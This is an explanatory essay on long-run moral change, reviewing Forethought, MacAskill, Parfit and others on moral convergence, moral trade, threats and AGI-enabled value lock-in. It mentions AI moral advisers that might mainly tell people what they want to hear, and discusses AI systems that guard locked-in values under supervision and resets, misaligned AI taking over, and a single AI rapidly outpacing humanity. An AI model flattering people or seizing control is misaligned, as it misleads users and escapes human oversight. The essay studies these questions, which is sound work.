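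The model shows that agreement with our own views is poor evidence of moral progress. It doesn't show that such progress is an illusion, because real changes in values are not random flips. We also sometimes have evidence that doesn't depend on modern opinion. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled at great risk, so we don't need modern values to know that slavery was bad for them.

People also tend to overlook changes that are losses by their own values, partly because pointing them out can be socially unacceptable. Forethought gives the example of total utilitarianism. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, so on this view smaller families have arguably caused an enormous loss of wellbeing. A utilitarian might also count mass imprisonment and excessive caution about nuclear power and new medicines as losses.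 Each of these judgements is disputable, and people with other moral views would list different losses, but few would see only gains.

### Values that outlive their causes

Morris's theory suggests that values should eventually change when the economy does. Some economists have found signs that values can lag by centuries. Where farmers have plenty of land and dig it with hoes, women do much of the work in the fields. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, and in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn asked whether it affected attitudes to women even after people stopped using ploughs.

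Researchers used ethnographic records of over 1,200 societies to estimate what share of each country's present population descends from people who farmed with ploughs. After allowing for differences in income, climate and history, they found that the share of women who were in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower in countries where everyone had such ancestors than in countries where no one did. Among daughters of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws and in the same job market, those whose ancestors had used ploughs were also less likely to work.

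Nunn and Wantchekon's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011) combined historical estimates of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of over 20,000 people in 17 countries. People from the groups that lost most were less likely to trust their relatives, neighbours and local councils. The researchers argue that raiders often relied on betrayal by people the victims knew, so distrust became a sensible habit that parents passed on. An increase of one standard deviation in a group's losses went with a fall in trust of about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect that accounts for at most about 2 per cent of the variation in trust between individuals. Ancestry seemed to matter about twice as much as where people now lived, which suggests that families carried the distrust with them.

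The economist Morgan Kelly challenged this kind of research in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred neighbouring districts may contain only as much independent information as ten scattered ones. A test that treats them as a hundred separate cases will make chance patterns look highly statistically significant. Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. In many cases, the noise explained the modern outcome at least as well as the historical variable had.

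One reply is that many of these studies, including these two, already adjust for similarity between neighbours, but they have to assume how far that similarity extends. A stronger reply is that the researchers also used other kinds of evidence. Nunn and Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors lived further from the coast, and so further from the slave ships, were more trusting, and that distance from the coast did not predict trust in the same way outside Africa. The plough study's evidence from immigrants' children removes the influence of where they live, though their parents' home countries still cluster geographically. Long cultural persistence therefore seems plausible, but the published effect sizes deserve less confidence than their precision suggests.

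Even if we accept those figures, old values can influence people for centuries and other forces can still have a larger effect. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about 34 per cent in 1950 to 60 per cent in 2000, a bigger change than the estimated effect of the plough.

### Mapping what could come next

Since history gives no reliable law of moral change, Danaher doesn't try to predict a single future. His method, which he compares to scenario planning, starts by breaking a system of values into parts: what counts as good and bad, whose interests count, how these are ranked, and whether people should maximise good things or, for instance, protect them. The system can change if people add or drop a good, widen or narrow the circle of beings who count, or alter the ranking. The end of slavery widened the circle or raised some people within it, while the rise of fascism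 did the reverse.

Danaher suggests mapping the possibilities by choosing a few dimensions along which a value can vary. Equality, for example, can mean equal opportunities or equal outcomes. A society can care a lot or a little about each, which gives four possible positions. Adding freedom and wellbeing creates more combinations, some of which may be impossible.

The next step is to ask what could move a society from one position to another. Danaher distinguishes intellectual causes, such as a new argument or an admired example, from material ones, such as a new technology, and expects each to influence the other. Historical studies, comparisons between cultures and psychological experiments can help identify these causes. He recommends that people from several disciplines work together, because a single author tends to focus on one technology and one favourite theory. His own model borrows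 from Morris but replaces energy with the form of intelligence that a society relies on most.

The space of possible values is far too large to explore. It includes a world in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees. Danaher sets such cases aside as implausible, and Hopster, in *Future value change*, proposes a test for whether a possibility is realistic. It must be compatible with everything we know and have some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. Nothing we know strictly rules out the knee-scratching world, but it fails the test because it has no such support.

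The return of steep hierarchy after the end of human labour easily passes the test of being realistic, because Morris's theory provides a mechanism and thousands of years of farming societies provide a precedent. A civilisation that uses digital minds without counting their interests also passes, with slavery and factory farming as precedents. This doesn't make either outcome likely. Hopster thinks that ranking future values by probability may be futile, and that people who want to guide decisions should first look for the changes that would do most harm and then check whether they are realistic. He takes this approach from climate research, where a collapse of the Gulf Stream this century may deserve planning even if it is highly unlikely according to models.

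Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on the goods that philosophers already list, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Sustainability became a widely held value only in the late twentieth century and doesn't reduce to anything on that list. Values can also fade. In England, being born outside marriage was a serious moral stain until the early twentieth century, but hardly anyone cares now.

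Sustainability is also a problem for Hopster's own test. Someone applying the test in 1700 would have found little precedent for a moral duty to limit the gases people release into the air, and no known mechanism that could produce one. He would answer that realistic possibilities depend on what people know at the time, so the list has to change as they learn more. That is reasonable for engineers planning a few decades ahead, but over the much longer periods relevant to a post-human civilisation, the test will probably miss some of the values that matter most.

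## Whether reflection and compromise would lead to good outcomes

Competition and economic change have mostly altered people's values without anyone intending it. Our descendants might instead try to work out what is good and bring it about. If they succeeded, it would hardly matter that very few possible futures are excellent. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them.

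Reflection would lead to good outcomes through moral convergence only if most of the people with power arrive at the same view, the view is right, and they care enough to act on it. A civilisation could meet two of these conditions and still do badly. It might unite behind a mistaken religion and devote whole galaxies to it. Or everyone might rightly conclude that they ought to give away most of what they own, but not care enough to do it.

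Forethought's argument also depends on people being motivated to do whatever is best, and so willing to change course as they learn more, since nobody yet knows what the best future contains. Someone who fights poverty because she cares about the poor, and would carry on even if she learned that something else did far more good, is doing good but does not have this motive. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it.

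Today's broad agreement on matters such as health and freedom is a poor reason for such optimism, partly because people have done little moral reflection, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Two people who leave the same spot one degree apart are still close together after ten metres, but after 100 miles they are about 1.7 miles apart. People who could redesign their own minds might move much further from their starting views. But this comparison assumes that the walkers have no common destination. Reflection could instead bring people's views closer together, so a lot depends on whether ethics has a common endpoint for them to reach.

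### If there is a moral truth to find

If moral realism is true, people are more likely to come to share the same moral beliefs, but they may not be motivated to learn the moral truth or act on it. There is no particular reason to expect a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone wants to match what people want, and Forethought expects that it would strike most people as very weird, even alien. If believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it, people might prefer not to find out, much as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If people can believe that something is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, they might learn the truth and carry on as before.

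The claim that the moral truth would seem alien is less well supported than the rest. Realists usually treat some moral intuitions as evidence, and people could hardly discover a truth that contradicted nearly all of them. Still, a familiar principle can have alien implications. For example, "make things go as well as possible" sounds harmless, but it could imply that people should replace themselves with something happier.

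Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that serious moral theories already agree much more than they seem to, and that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) sets out his argument. In Parfit's version of Kant's ethics, people should follow principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. He also held that everyone has reason to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and that no other reasons decisively outweigh this one. Everyone could therefore rationally choose the principles that would make things go best, which are the ones rule consequentialism recommends. Parfit added that nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so they also pass the contractualist test.

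Parfit's argument depends heavily on the premise about impartial reasons. A mother who thinks she has stronger reason to save her own child than to produce the best outcome could rationally refuse the principles. Philosophers from all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misdescribed their views. Baumann accepts the convergence for the sake of argument, but objects that the theories would still disagree about why an act is right. That is a problem for Parfit's defence of realism, but it wouldn't stop a civilisation from agreeing on what to do if the theories recommended the same act in every situation. A more serious problem for the far future is that people could all agree to make things go best while disagreeing about what is best. For example, one person might want a galaxy full of bliss and another a galaxy full of wildlife.

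The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not decide whether people should do what is best for themselves or what is best for everyone, because the two principles seemed equally credible to him. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) offers an evolutionary argument that might break the tie. Evolution can explain why people favour themselves, whether or not they ought to, but it cannot so easily explain a belief in equal concern for everyone, which would not have helped our ancestors to leave descendants. Perhaps, then, people grasp that principle by reasoning, as they grasp mathematics. If so, we should expect other rational beings to reach it too.

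In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which borrows their title, Crisp (2025) replies that evolution would not have favoured pure egoism either. It would have favoured people who cared about themselves and their relatives, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite leading thinkers in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism as evidence of convergence. Crisp answers that benevolence in these traditions mostly depends on people's roles and on returning favours, which is far from equal concern for everyone. An egoist could cite the same traditions in favour of reasonable self-love.

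Other critics think the evolutionary argument is self-defeating. According to *Evolution and impartiality*, if the argument discredits our partiality towards ourselves and our families, it also discredits our conviction that suffering is bad. If we can defend that conviction, the argument against partiality fails. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that impartial benevolence is open to the same kind of doubt as self-interest.

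Suppose two options involve the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose that one. But people mostly argue about how much happiness would justify how much injustice, and Crisp thinks convergence on that question looks as distant as it did a century ago.

Even the optimists disagree about which moral theory is right. Parfit arrived at rule consequentialism, whereas *The Point of View of the Universe*, by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. Disagreement with other thinkers deeply unsettled Parfit, and in *On What Matters, Volume III* he tried to show that many rival theories about the nature of morality are also compatible. He claimed that actual deep disagreement would threaten our beliefs much more than the mere possibility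 of disagreement between ideal reasoners. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) objects that he gave no argument for this. The possibility alone is a problem for forecasting, because if fully informed people could hold either of two views, the one that governs a civilisation may depend on who happens to be in charge.

### If there is no such truth

On the simplest anti-realist view, what is good relative to you is whatever you now prefer. People's present preferences conflict, so the future cannot converge on all of them. A more sophisticated anti-realist view appeals to what people would prefer after ideal reflection, so convergence depends on whether different people would end up with the same preferences.

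Forethought doubts that reflection and compromise would lead to good outcomes, because ethics has many "free parameters", questions that facts and logic don't settle. Two people who both conclude that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had, and on which brains or computers produce them most efficiently. People who also value other things would have to agree on how much weight to give each one.

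A made-up example shows how small chances of disagreement add up. If a great future depends on five such questions, and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have a 59 per cent chance of agreeing on all five. With 50 questions, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. The calculation treats the questions as independent, which is too pessimistic, because people who agree on one moral question often agree on others.

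People might also disagree about how to reflect. In *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021), Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with perfect information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is light bouncing between microscopic mirrors to carry out a computation that no human concept describes. He says the computation is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply turned into an alien, and doubts that the question has an answer.

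The same difficulty arises on a human scale. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If ideal reflection includes reading it, an altruist's "true" values are selfish. The order in which someone reads books or has experiences could also affect the values they end up with. People would approve of the process afterwards, but that is little reassurance, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might approve of the brainwashing. We also can't simply use whatever method of reflection each person prefers now, because people may be torn between several methods or prefer one that leads them into error.

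One of Carlsmith's readers suggested improving a person in small steps, with each version deciding how to make the next. This seems a sensible way to remove obvious mistakes, but the reader accepted that it would eventually raise the same hard questions.

Carlsmith expects limited agreement among his plausible idealised selves, hardly any of whom would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. This gives some hope that reflection would rule out many cruel or pointless futures. That might be enough on an easygoing view, where a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best. It falls well short of the precise agreement needed if only a narrow range of futures are that good.

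Many people expect humans to converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought finds this less plausible than either convergence among many kinds of mind or almost no convergence. Shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out one precise future. Anything strong enough to make all humans converge on one, such as overwhelmingly good arguments, would probably make aliens and AI systems converge on it too. But if humans only need to converge on a broad range of futures, their shared nature could be enough.

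### What superintelligent advice could do

Perhaps people disagree about ethics because they are bad at reasoning about it. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Superintelligent advisers could do much better. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and an adviser that could predict them might end the dispute. Forethought also expects that AI could run billions of reflections on each person's behalf, some of them simulating millions of years of thought.

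People would still decide what to ask and whether to listen. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. Few people would cancel a birthday present for their partner just because they suspected that, after years of reflection, they could no longer justify putting their partner ahead of strangers. Even someone willing to listen might be unable to follow the argument. Forethought gives the example of trying to explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

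AI advice on moral questions might also be bad. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says he sees no strong reason why AI systems could not reason about morality as humans do. But skills are much easier to train when there are plenty of agreed right answers, and in ethics there often aren't. Developers could end up with systems that produce something like moral reasoning but mainly tell people what they want to hear. Some false ideas may also be so persuasive that almost everyone who considers them adopts them permanently. A society that used AI to explore every possible argument would presumably come across more of these ideas.

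### What extreme wealth could do

People in a post-human civilisation might be millions or billions of times richer than we are, and there is a simple argument that this would make them generous. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a hundredth adds almost nothing, but helping a second stranger does about as much good as helping the first. So even someone who cares only slightly about others should eventually find it better, by their own standards, to give away their next pound than to spend it on themselves.

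Suppose someone with wealth W spends c on themselves and gives away the rest, and chooses c to maximise

K × ln(c) + (W − c)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly, and K measures how much the person cares about their own consumption. The person does best by spending K on themselves and giving away the rest. If K is £1 million, a person with £1 million gives nothing, a person with £10 million gives 90 per cent, and a billionaire gives 99.9 per cent.

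The argument depends on selfish wants running out while altruistic ones don't. Forethought replies that some selfish wants may never run out. Someone might always want more years of bliss, more copies of themselves, or more galaxies than their rival. If such a person valued adding a pound's worth of galaxies to their collection even 1 per cent more than doing a pound's worth of good, they would spend all their surplus on galaxies. Others might mean well but spend their surplus on a misguided ideology, which would do no more good.

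If altruism took over as soon as people had everything they wanted for themselves, it should already be visible among billionaires, who can buy almost anything. Forethought's figures show little sign of this. In 2025 billionaires owned about $16 trillion, which at a 5 per cent real return would give them $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. They gave away about $50 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. Forethought admits that this is weak evidence, because some billionaires may intend to give much more later or when they die, and people who become billionaires may care more about money than most.

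### Trade between moral views

The future could be great even if only a minority reaches the right moral view and cares about acting on it, because that minority could bargain with everyone else. Forethought considers minorities as small as one in a million, and thinks such bargaining is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of possible futures would be that good.

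In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends who make such a bargain. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat, and both think the world is better as a result. Opponents can trade too. If Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher is about to give the same amount to a gun-control charity, their gifts will roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam.

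The gains could be much larger when people are dividing up the universe. In one of Forethought's examples, most people have fairly ordinary values and would see a common-sense utopia as close to the best possible future. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority take the Milky Way, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach.

Suppose the utilitarians start with a thousandth of all resources. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, their share is 20 million galaxies, and by their standards the future is worth about 0.001 if the rest go to waste. After the trade they have every galaxy except the Milky Way, and the future is worth almost exactly 1. The majority also get nearly everything they wanted, because distant galaxies meant little to them. The utilitarians can offer only their small stake in the Milky Way and whatever else the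 majority might want, but that could be enough. The majority might still demand more if they knew how much the utilitarians wanted the other galaxies, or refuse to trade if they found the utilitarians' plans repugnant.

Other kinds of differences would leave room for trade. Some groups might want resources soon while others are happy to wait, or some might accept the risk that a distant galaxy is already inhabited. Moorhouse contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for successors radically unlike us, and thinks they might find a compromise too. Sometimes groups can share resources without dividing them. If one group values only bliss and another values mainly wisdom, each scores the future at 0.5 when they split everything equally. If they instead create beings who are both blissful and wise, each might score it at 0.9.

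Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping his promise and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would solve the problem of broken promises. Contracts are less help in establishing what Paul would have done without a deal, which he may not know himself.

Moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who trade. The result could be worse by everyone else's standards, or by the correct moral standard if moral realism is true. Ord thinks it unlikely that trade would usually make things worse, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. Such clustering is harder to believe in if the truth is as alien as Forethought expects.

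### When both sides want everything

Trade works well in the Milky Way example because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. It does much less for two groups with linear views, meaning that each thinks twice the resources, used equally well, are twice as good. Suppose each group holds half the galaxies, values all galaxies equally, and sees no value in how the other group uses them. Each scores the future at 0.5. Whenever one group gains a galaxy, the other loses one, so the two scores add up to 1 and no exchange can raise both. Tossing a coin for everything doesn't help, since each group values an even chance of getting all the galaxies as much as having half of them for certain.

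Two groups with different values could both gain by sharing galaxies, but only if each thought the shared use was more than half as good as its own ideal. That is unlikely if each wants one very specific arrangement of matter. Groups whose values seem similar may have the least to trade. For example, two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

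Forethought expects linear preferences to become much more common, because reflection may lead people to adopt them and because rich people will already have satisfied their other wants. It guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic when bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about one in 100 of the people with roughly linear preferences. If everyone with such preferences ended up with an equal share of nearly all the galaxies, the altruists would hold about 1 per cent. Even if the altruists all agreed on the correct moral view, the future would be worth only about 0.01 by that view's standard.

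The timing of a deal could therefore matter a lot. If people bargained today, many might settle for long, comfortable lives and leave the distant galaxies to whoever wanted them. Once they had such lives, their remaining wants might be linear and much harder to satisfy.

Trade can also fail because the law forbids it. A majority might ban something that matters little to them but that a minority values above everything else. MacAskill compares this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy. And if only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right view.

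### Threats

When groups with different values bargain, one can threaten to do something another considers terrible unless it gets what it wants. Someone who turns down an ordinary trade is no worse off than if the offer had never existed, but someone who turns down a threat may be much worse off, and giving in still means losing resources. Ord mentions a milder version of this problem, in which a person who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat so that others will pay him to stop.

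Threats that people carry out could do great damage even if they are rare. Suppose they use 1 per cent of all resources and good uses take the other 99. If bad things count for as much as good things, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they count for 50 times as much, it is worth 0.49, and if they count for 99 times as much, it is worth nothing. Threats could also do harm without anyone carrying them out. People with the right moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

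Forethought works out what trade and compromise would achieve according to different moral views if a small but meaningful share of resources were used to carry out threats. A bounded view sets an upper limit on value, and may count good and bad things separately or jointly.

| If the correct view has | The likely result is |
|---|---|
| An upper limit, joint counting, and bad things that weigh no more than moderately | A mostly-great future |
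| An upper limit, joint counting, and bad things that weigh heavily | Less than a mostly-great future |
| An upper limit, separate counting, and a lower limit at least as far from zero | A future no better than extinction |
| An upper limit, separate counting, and no lower limit or a very distant one | A future worse than extinction |
| No upper limit, and bad things that weigh no more than moderately | Uncertain: mostly great only if other groups' aims are unusually compatible with it |
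| No upper limit, and bad things that weigh heavily | Less than a mostly-great future |

If people could prevent such threats, compromise would fall short only on the linear views. Forethought concludes that preventing them deserves a great deal of effort, even if that requires some sacrifice. It also recommends giving a small share of resources to views that need little to satisfy them, since that could produce a near-best future by their standards and take little from anyone else.

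The table's more pessimistic rows depend on threats being carried out, and Forethought doesn't estimate how often that would happen. Successful threats don't need to be carried out, so the share of resources involved might be tiny. But if bad things are counted separately from good ones, even one star system in 10²² can be too much. Forethought is also unsure whether groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

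MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of the possibility of compromise. He warns that his optimism leaves aside s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale. That is a large exception, since threats are one way such suffering could come about.

### Good outcomes that nobody aimed at

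Economic growth has made humanity vastly richer, although hardly anyone was trying to enrich the whole world. As Adam Smith observed, we get our dinner because the butcher and the baker look after their own interests. Perhaps people pursuing their own interests could produce a great future in the same way.

Forethought thinks this unlikely if the target is narrow, because too many valuable things don't benefit anyone who could provide them. A selfish person has no reason to create happy people on a distant planet, and may have a reason to create digital servants with poor lives. Beauty or wild nature might matter even if they benefit no one. People may also be wrong about what is good for them. For example, if hedonism is true, a person might benefit most from becoming a machine for generating pleasant experiences, which most people would refuse to do.

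Some good things would come about even if nobody valued them for their own sake, because they are useful. Almost any ambitious civilisation will acquire knowledge and build remarkable machines, and if these are valuable in themselves, they will make the future better. But people produce less of something when they want it only as a means to something else. For example, someone who reads to be well informed will own fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

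The strongest argument that self-interest would lead to a good future combines two philosophical claims. The first is that the value of a future is the total wellbeing of everyone in it. The second is that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that having such an experience makes a person more likely to believe it is good. People looking for a better life would then tend to discover the same experiences, and selfish people might fill the universe with much the same things as altruists. Forethought sees some merit in both claims but isn't confident of either. Even if both are true, the best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, just as a bat couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Someone who cared only about her own happiness would have no reason to create a different mind to enjoy them.

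## How values could become permanent

Reflection and bargaining can improve a civilisation's values only while those values can still change, and so far they always have. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but one and promised, in the names he gave his monuments, that they would stand forever. After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to their old religion and tore many of the monuments down. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that Akhenaten might have prevented this if he could have enforced stability, and argues that AGI would make such enforcement possible.

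In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which becomes much harder to change once it has cooled. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls several of the claims behind this picture contentious, including that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". The argument that AGI could make values permanent doesn't depend on that pattern, because a new technology could allow a culture to become rigid even if none ever has.

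### What counts as lock-in

Forethought defines global value lock-in as a point before which many different values could have won out, and after which the powerful are very unlikely to adopt values outside a much smaller set. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends. Forethought also uses the term for lock-in that ends sooner, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future.

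"Very unlikely" here means unlikely to an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Such an observer would still treat the weather and the DNA of future people as matters of chance. We can therefore say there is a 50 per cent chance that an institution is very stable. The 50 per cent expresses our ignorance of how stable the institution actually is.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a different definition, on which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". If an immortal emperor could abolish the state religion at any time but never will, the religion is locked in on Forethought's definition, but not on Ord's if the emperor counts among the people who might change it. Ord's definition is harder to apply if AI systems guard the religion and their designers built them to dislike changing it,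 because it is unclear whether they are unable to change it or merely unwilling. Forethought's definition avoids this problem because it depends only on what will probably happen.

Forethought's definition of lock-in has the disadvantage of covering very different cases. It applies both to a ruler who rashly freezes their current opinions for all time and to a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains open to doing so. Calling something lock-in therefore doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong.

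In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers not to rely on the word "lock-in" because it suggests a state with no way out. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but don't. Society might also keep changing after a decisive event. For example, if the United States rather than China became dominant after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might be unrecognisable a few thousand years later, but which country became dominant could still have made the far future better or worse.

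He therefore looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the future to be. He calls this persistent path-dependence. He treats lock-in as a high degree of it, with no sharp point at which lock-in begins.

### Storing values in minds

Anyone who wants to make a set of values permanent first has to record it. Writing is a poor way to do this. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask its writers about moral problems that new technologies have created since. Forethought proposes storing whole minds, which could answer such questions. An institution might keep emulations of its founders. If emulation never works, an AGI could question the founders at length about what they would want in a wide range of awkward cases, and keep enough information about them to predict their answers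 in others.

This could preserve complicated values, such as a commitment to democratic decisions, reverence for a particular religion, or doing whatever a certain group of people would have wanted. It wouldn't work for sets of values that include an objection to lock-in.

Stored data decays, and the simplest protection is to keep several copies and restore them all to whatever version the majority agree on. Suppose each copy has probability p of becoming corrupted between one check and the next. The majority of three copies fails if two or three of them become corrupted:

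P(majority of three fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 per cent, this is 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. The table gives the result for other numbers of copies, assuming one check a year.

| Copies | Chance of failure in one year | Chance of failure at some point in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically certain |
| 3 | About 3 in 10,000 | Practically certain |
| 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.9% |
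| 7 | About 1 in 3 million | 29% |
| 21 | About 3 in 10¹⁷ | About 3 in 100 billion |

Five copies are safe for a human lifetime but nearly useless over a million years. Only a few more are needed to fix that, and with 21 copies the risk is only about 3 in 100,000 even over a trillion years. An institution can protect computation the same way, by splitting a calculation into steps, running each step on several machines, and passing on the most common answer. More efficient methods exist for both purposes.

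This assumes that copies fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Copies on three computers in the same building aren't independent, because one fire could destroy them all. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an event that ruins every copy, adding more copies can't reduce the annual risk of losing them all below 1 in 10,000.

Forethought proposes spreading the copies across the Earth and eventually across space. It adds that events large enough to destroy a copy are usually noticeable, so the institution could replace lost copies one at a time. This works well against fires and meteors, but less well against a software flaw that every copy shares or an enemy trying to destroy all of them. Error correction would also preserve any mistakes in how the founders described their values, and with 21 copies those mistakes would last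 for a trillion years.

### Consulting the founders again

Somebody also has to act on the stored values. AI systems could do this only if people solved the alignment problem of giving them the intended goals, which nobody has done yet. Forethought argues that lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of this problem. The systems could be about as capable as humans rather than superintelligent. An institution that already dominated the world could ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. Its founders might also accept systems that matched their values imperfectly, since human heirs would not share all their values either. If people deploy AGI widely without solving even this version, Forethought thinks a world ruled by misaligned AI is more likely than a human world that carries on as before.

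A harder problem is that AI systems have to keep learning, and learning might change their goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and the values of AI systems may be too, so learning could alter them. If a system's goals were instead stored in a separate file, learning about the world would not affect them, and error correction would be nearly enough to preserve them. Concepts can also change their meaning. A system with the goal of protecting citizens might discover that minds can merge or divide, and would then have to decide how many citizens there were.

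Forethought's remedy is for the institution to keep and consult a well-tested version of the original mind that hasn't learned anything since the beginning. For each difficult case, the institution starts several fresh copies and tells them only what they need to know to judge it. Different copies hear the evidence in different orders, and some advise on how to brief the others. The copies then discuss the case and decide it. The systems that do the everyday work try to do what this group would recommend, while other systems supervise them, test them in simulated emergencies and often reset them to an earlier state. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution meant.

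The institution still needs a way to tell drift from ordinary learning. One sign of drift is that the updated mind contradicts something its founders stated plainly. Another is that its verdict depends on the order in which it heard the arguments. The institution could also give an older version of the mind a fair summary of the updated one's decision and see whether the older version objects. But a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible. Someone from 1700 who heard only that doctors now remove healthy kidneys from healthy people would probably not guess that the donors are saving their relatives' lives. Forethought therefore suggests the older version should object only if it is very confident.

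Asking many copies removes random drift, but it doesn't help if the same facts would lead every copy to abandon the founding values. Forethought accepts this but replies that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to learn those facts. It could choose a safe but imperfect option, train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument, and keep everyone else away from it. In the extreme, it could stop all philosophy or all technological progress.

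The objection that learning minds drift shows that lock-in could require great sacrifices, not that it is impossible. A society that stopped developing technology too early might never leave Earth, and would then end when the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable in a few billion years. Forethought also concedes that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy might eventually converge on similar behaviour. If they did, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could preserve a wide variety of values.

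If the AI systems have moral status, repeatedly resetting them and putting them through simulated emergencies could also be a terrible wrong, whatever values the institution was trying to protect.

### Removing what used to bring regimes down

Regimes have usually fallen because of foreign enemies, the deaths of their leaders, new technologies or rebellion. Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Forethought argues that a future regime could avoid all of these causes. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems that shared its goals wouldn't grow old or join a coup. Once a society had invented all the major technologies, a point called technological maturity, new inventions would stop disrupting it.

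To stay in power, a dominant institution would mainly have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space that it didn't control. If its loyal AI systems greatly outnumbered everyone else, it would need only a small share of them for surveillance. Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that could block the Sun for a few years, and a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy.

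All this assumes that the institution is already dominant. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, thinks this assumption is the weak point in MacAskill's version of the argument in *What We Owe the Future*. He says the only scenario in the book that comes close to producing such a power is one where a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he is sceptical of such scenarios. His objection has less force against Forethought, which imagines that most of the world's economic and military powers might set up the institution by agreement. But Forethought claims only that this is feasible, and getting the great powers to agree could be the hardest step.

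MacAskill argues that one country might become dominant without such an agreement because he expects AI to make growth accelerate, so that a small lead could become decisive. Suppose two countries each have a percentage growth rate proportional to their size, and one starts 11 per cent larger than the other. By the time the leader has grown a hundredfold, it is 12 times as large as its rival. If both had grown at the same constant percentage rate, it would still be only 11 per cent larger. The example leaves out how the weaker country might respond, such as by stealing or buying the technology, or threatening war while it still could.

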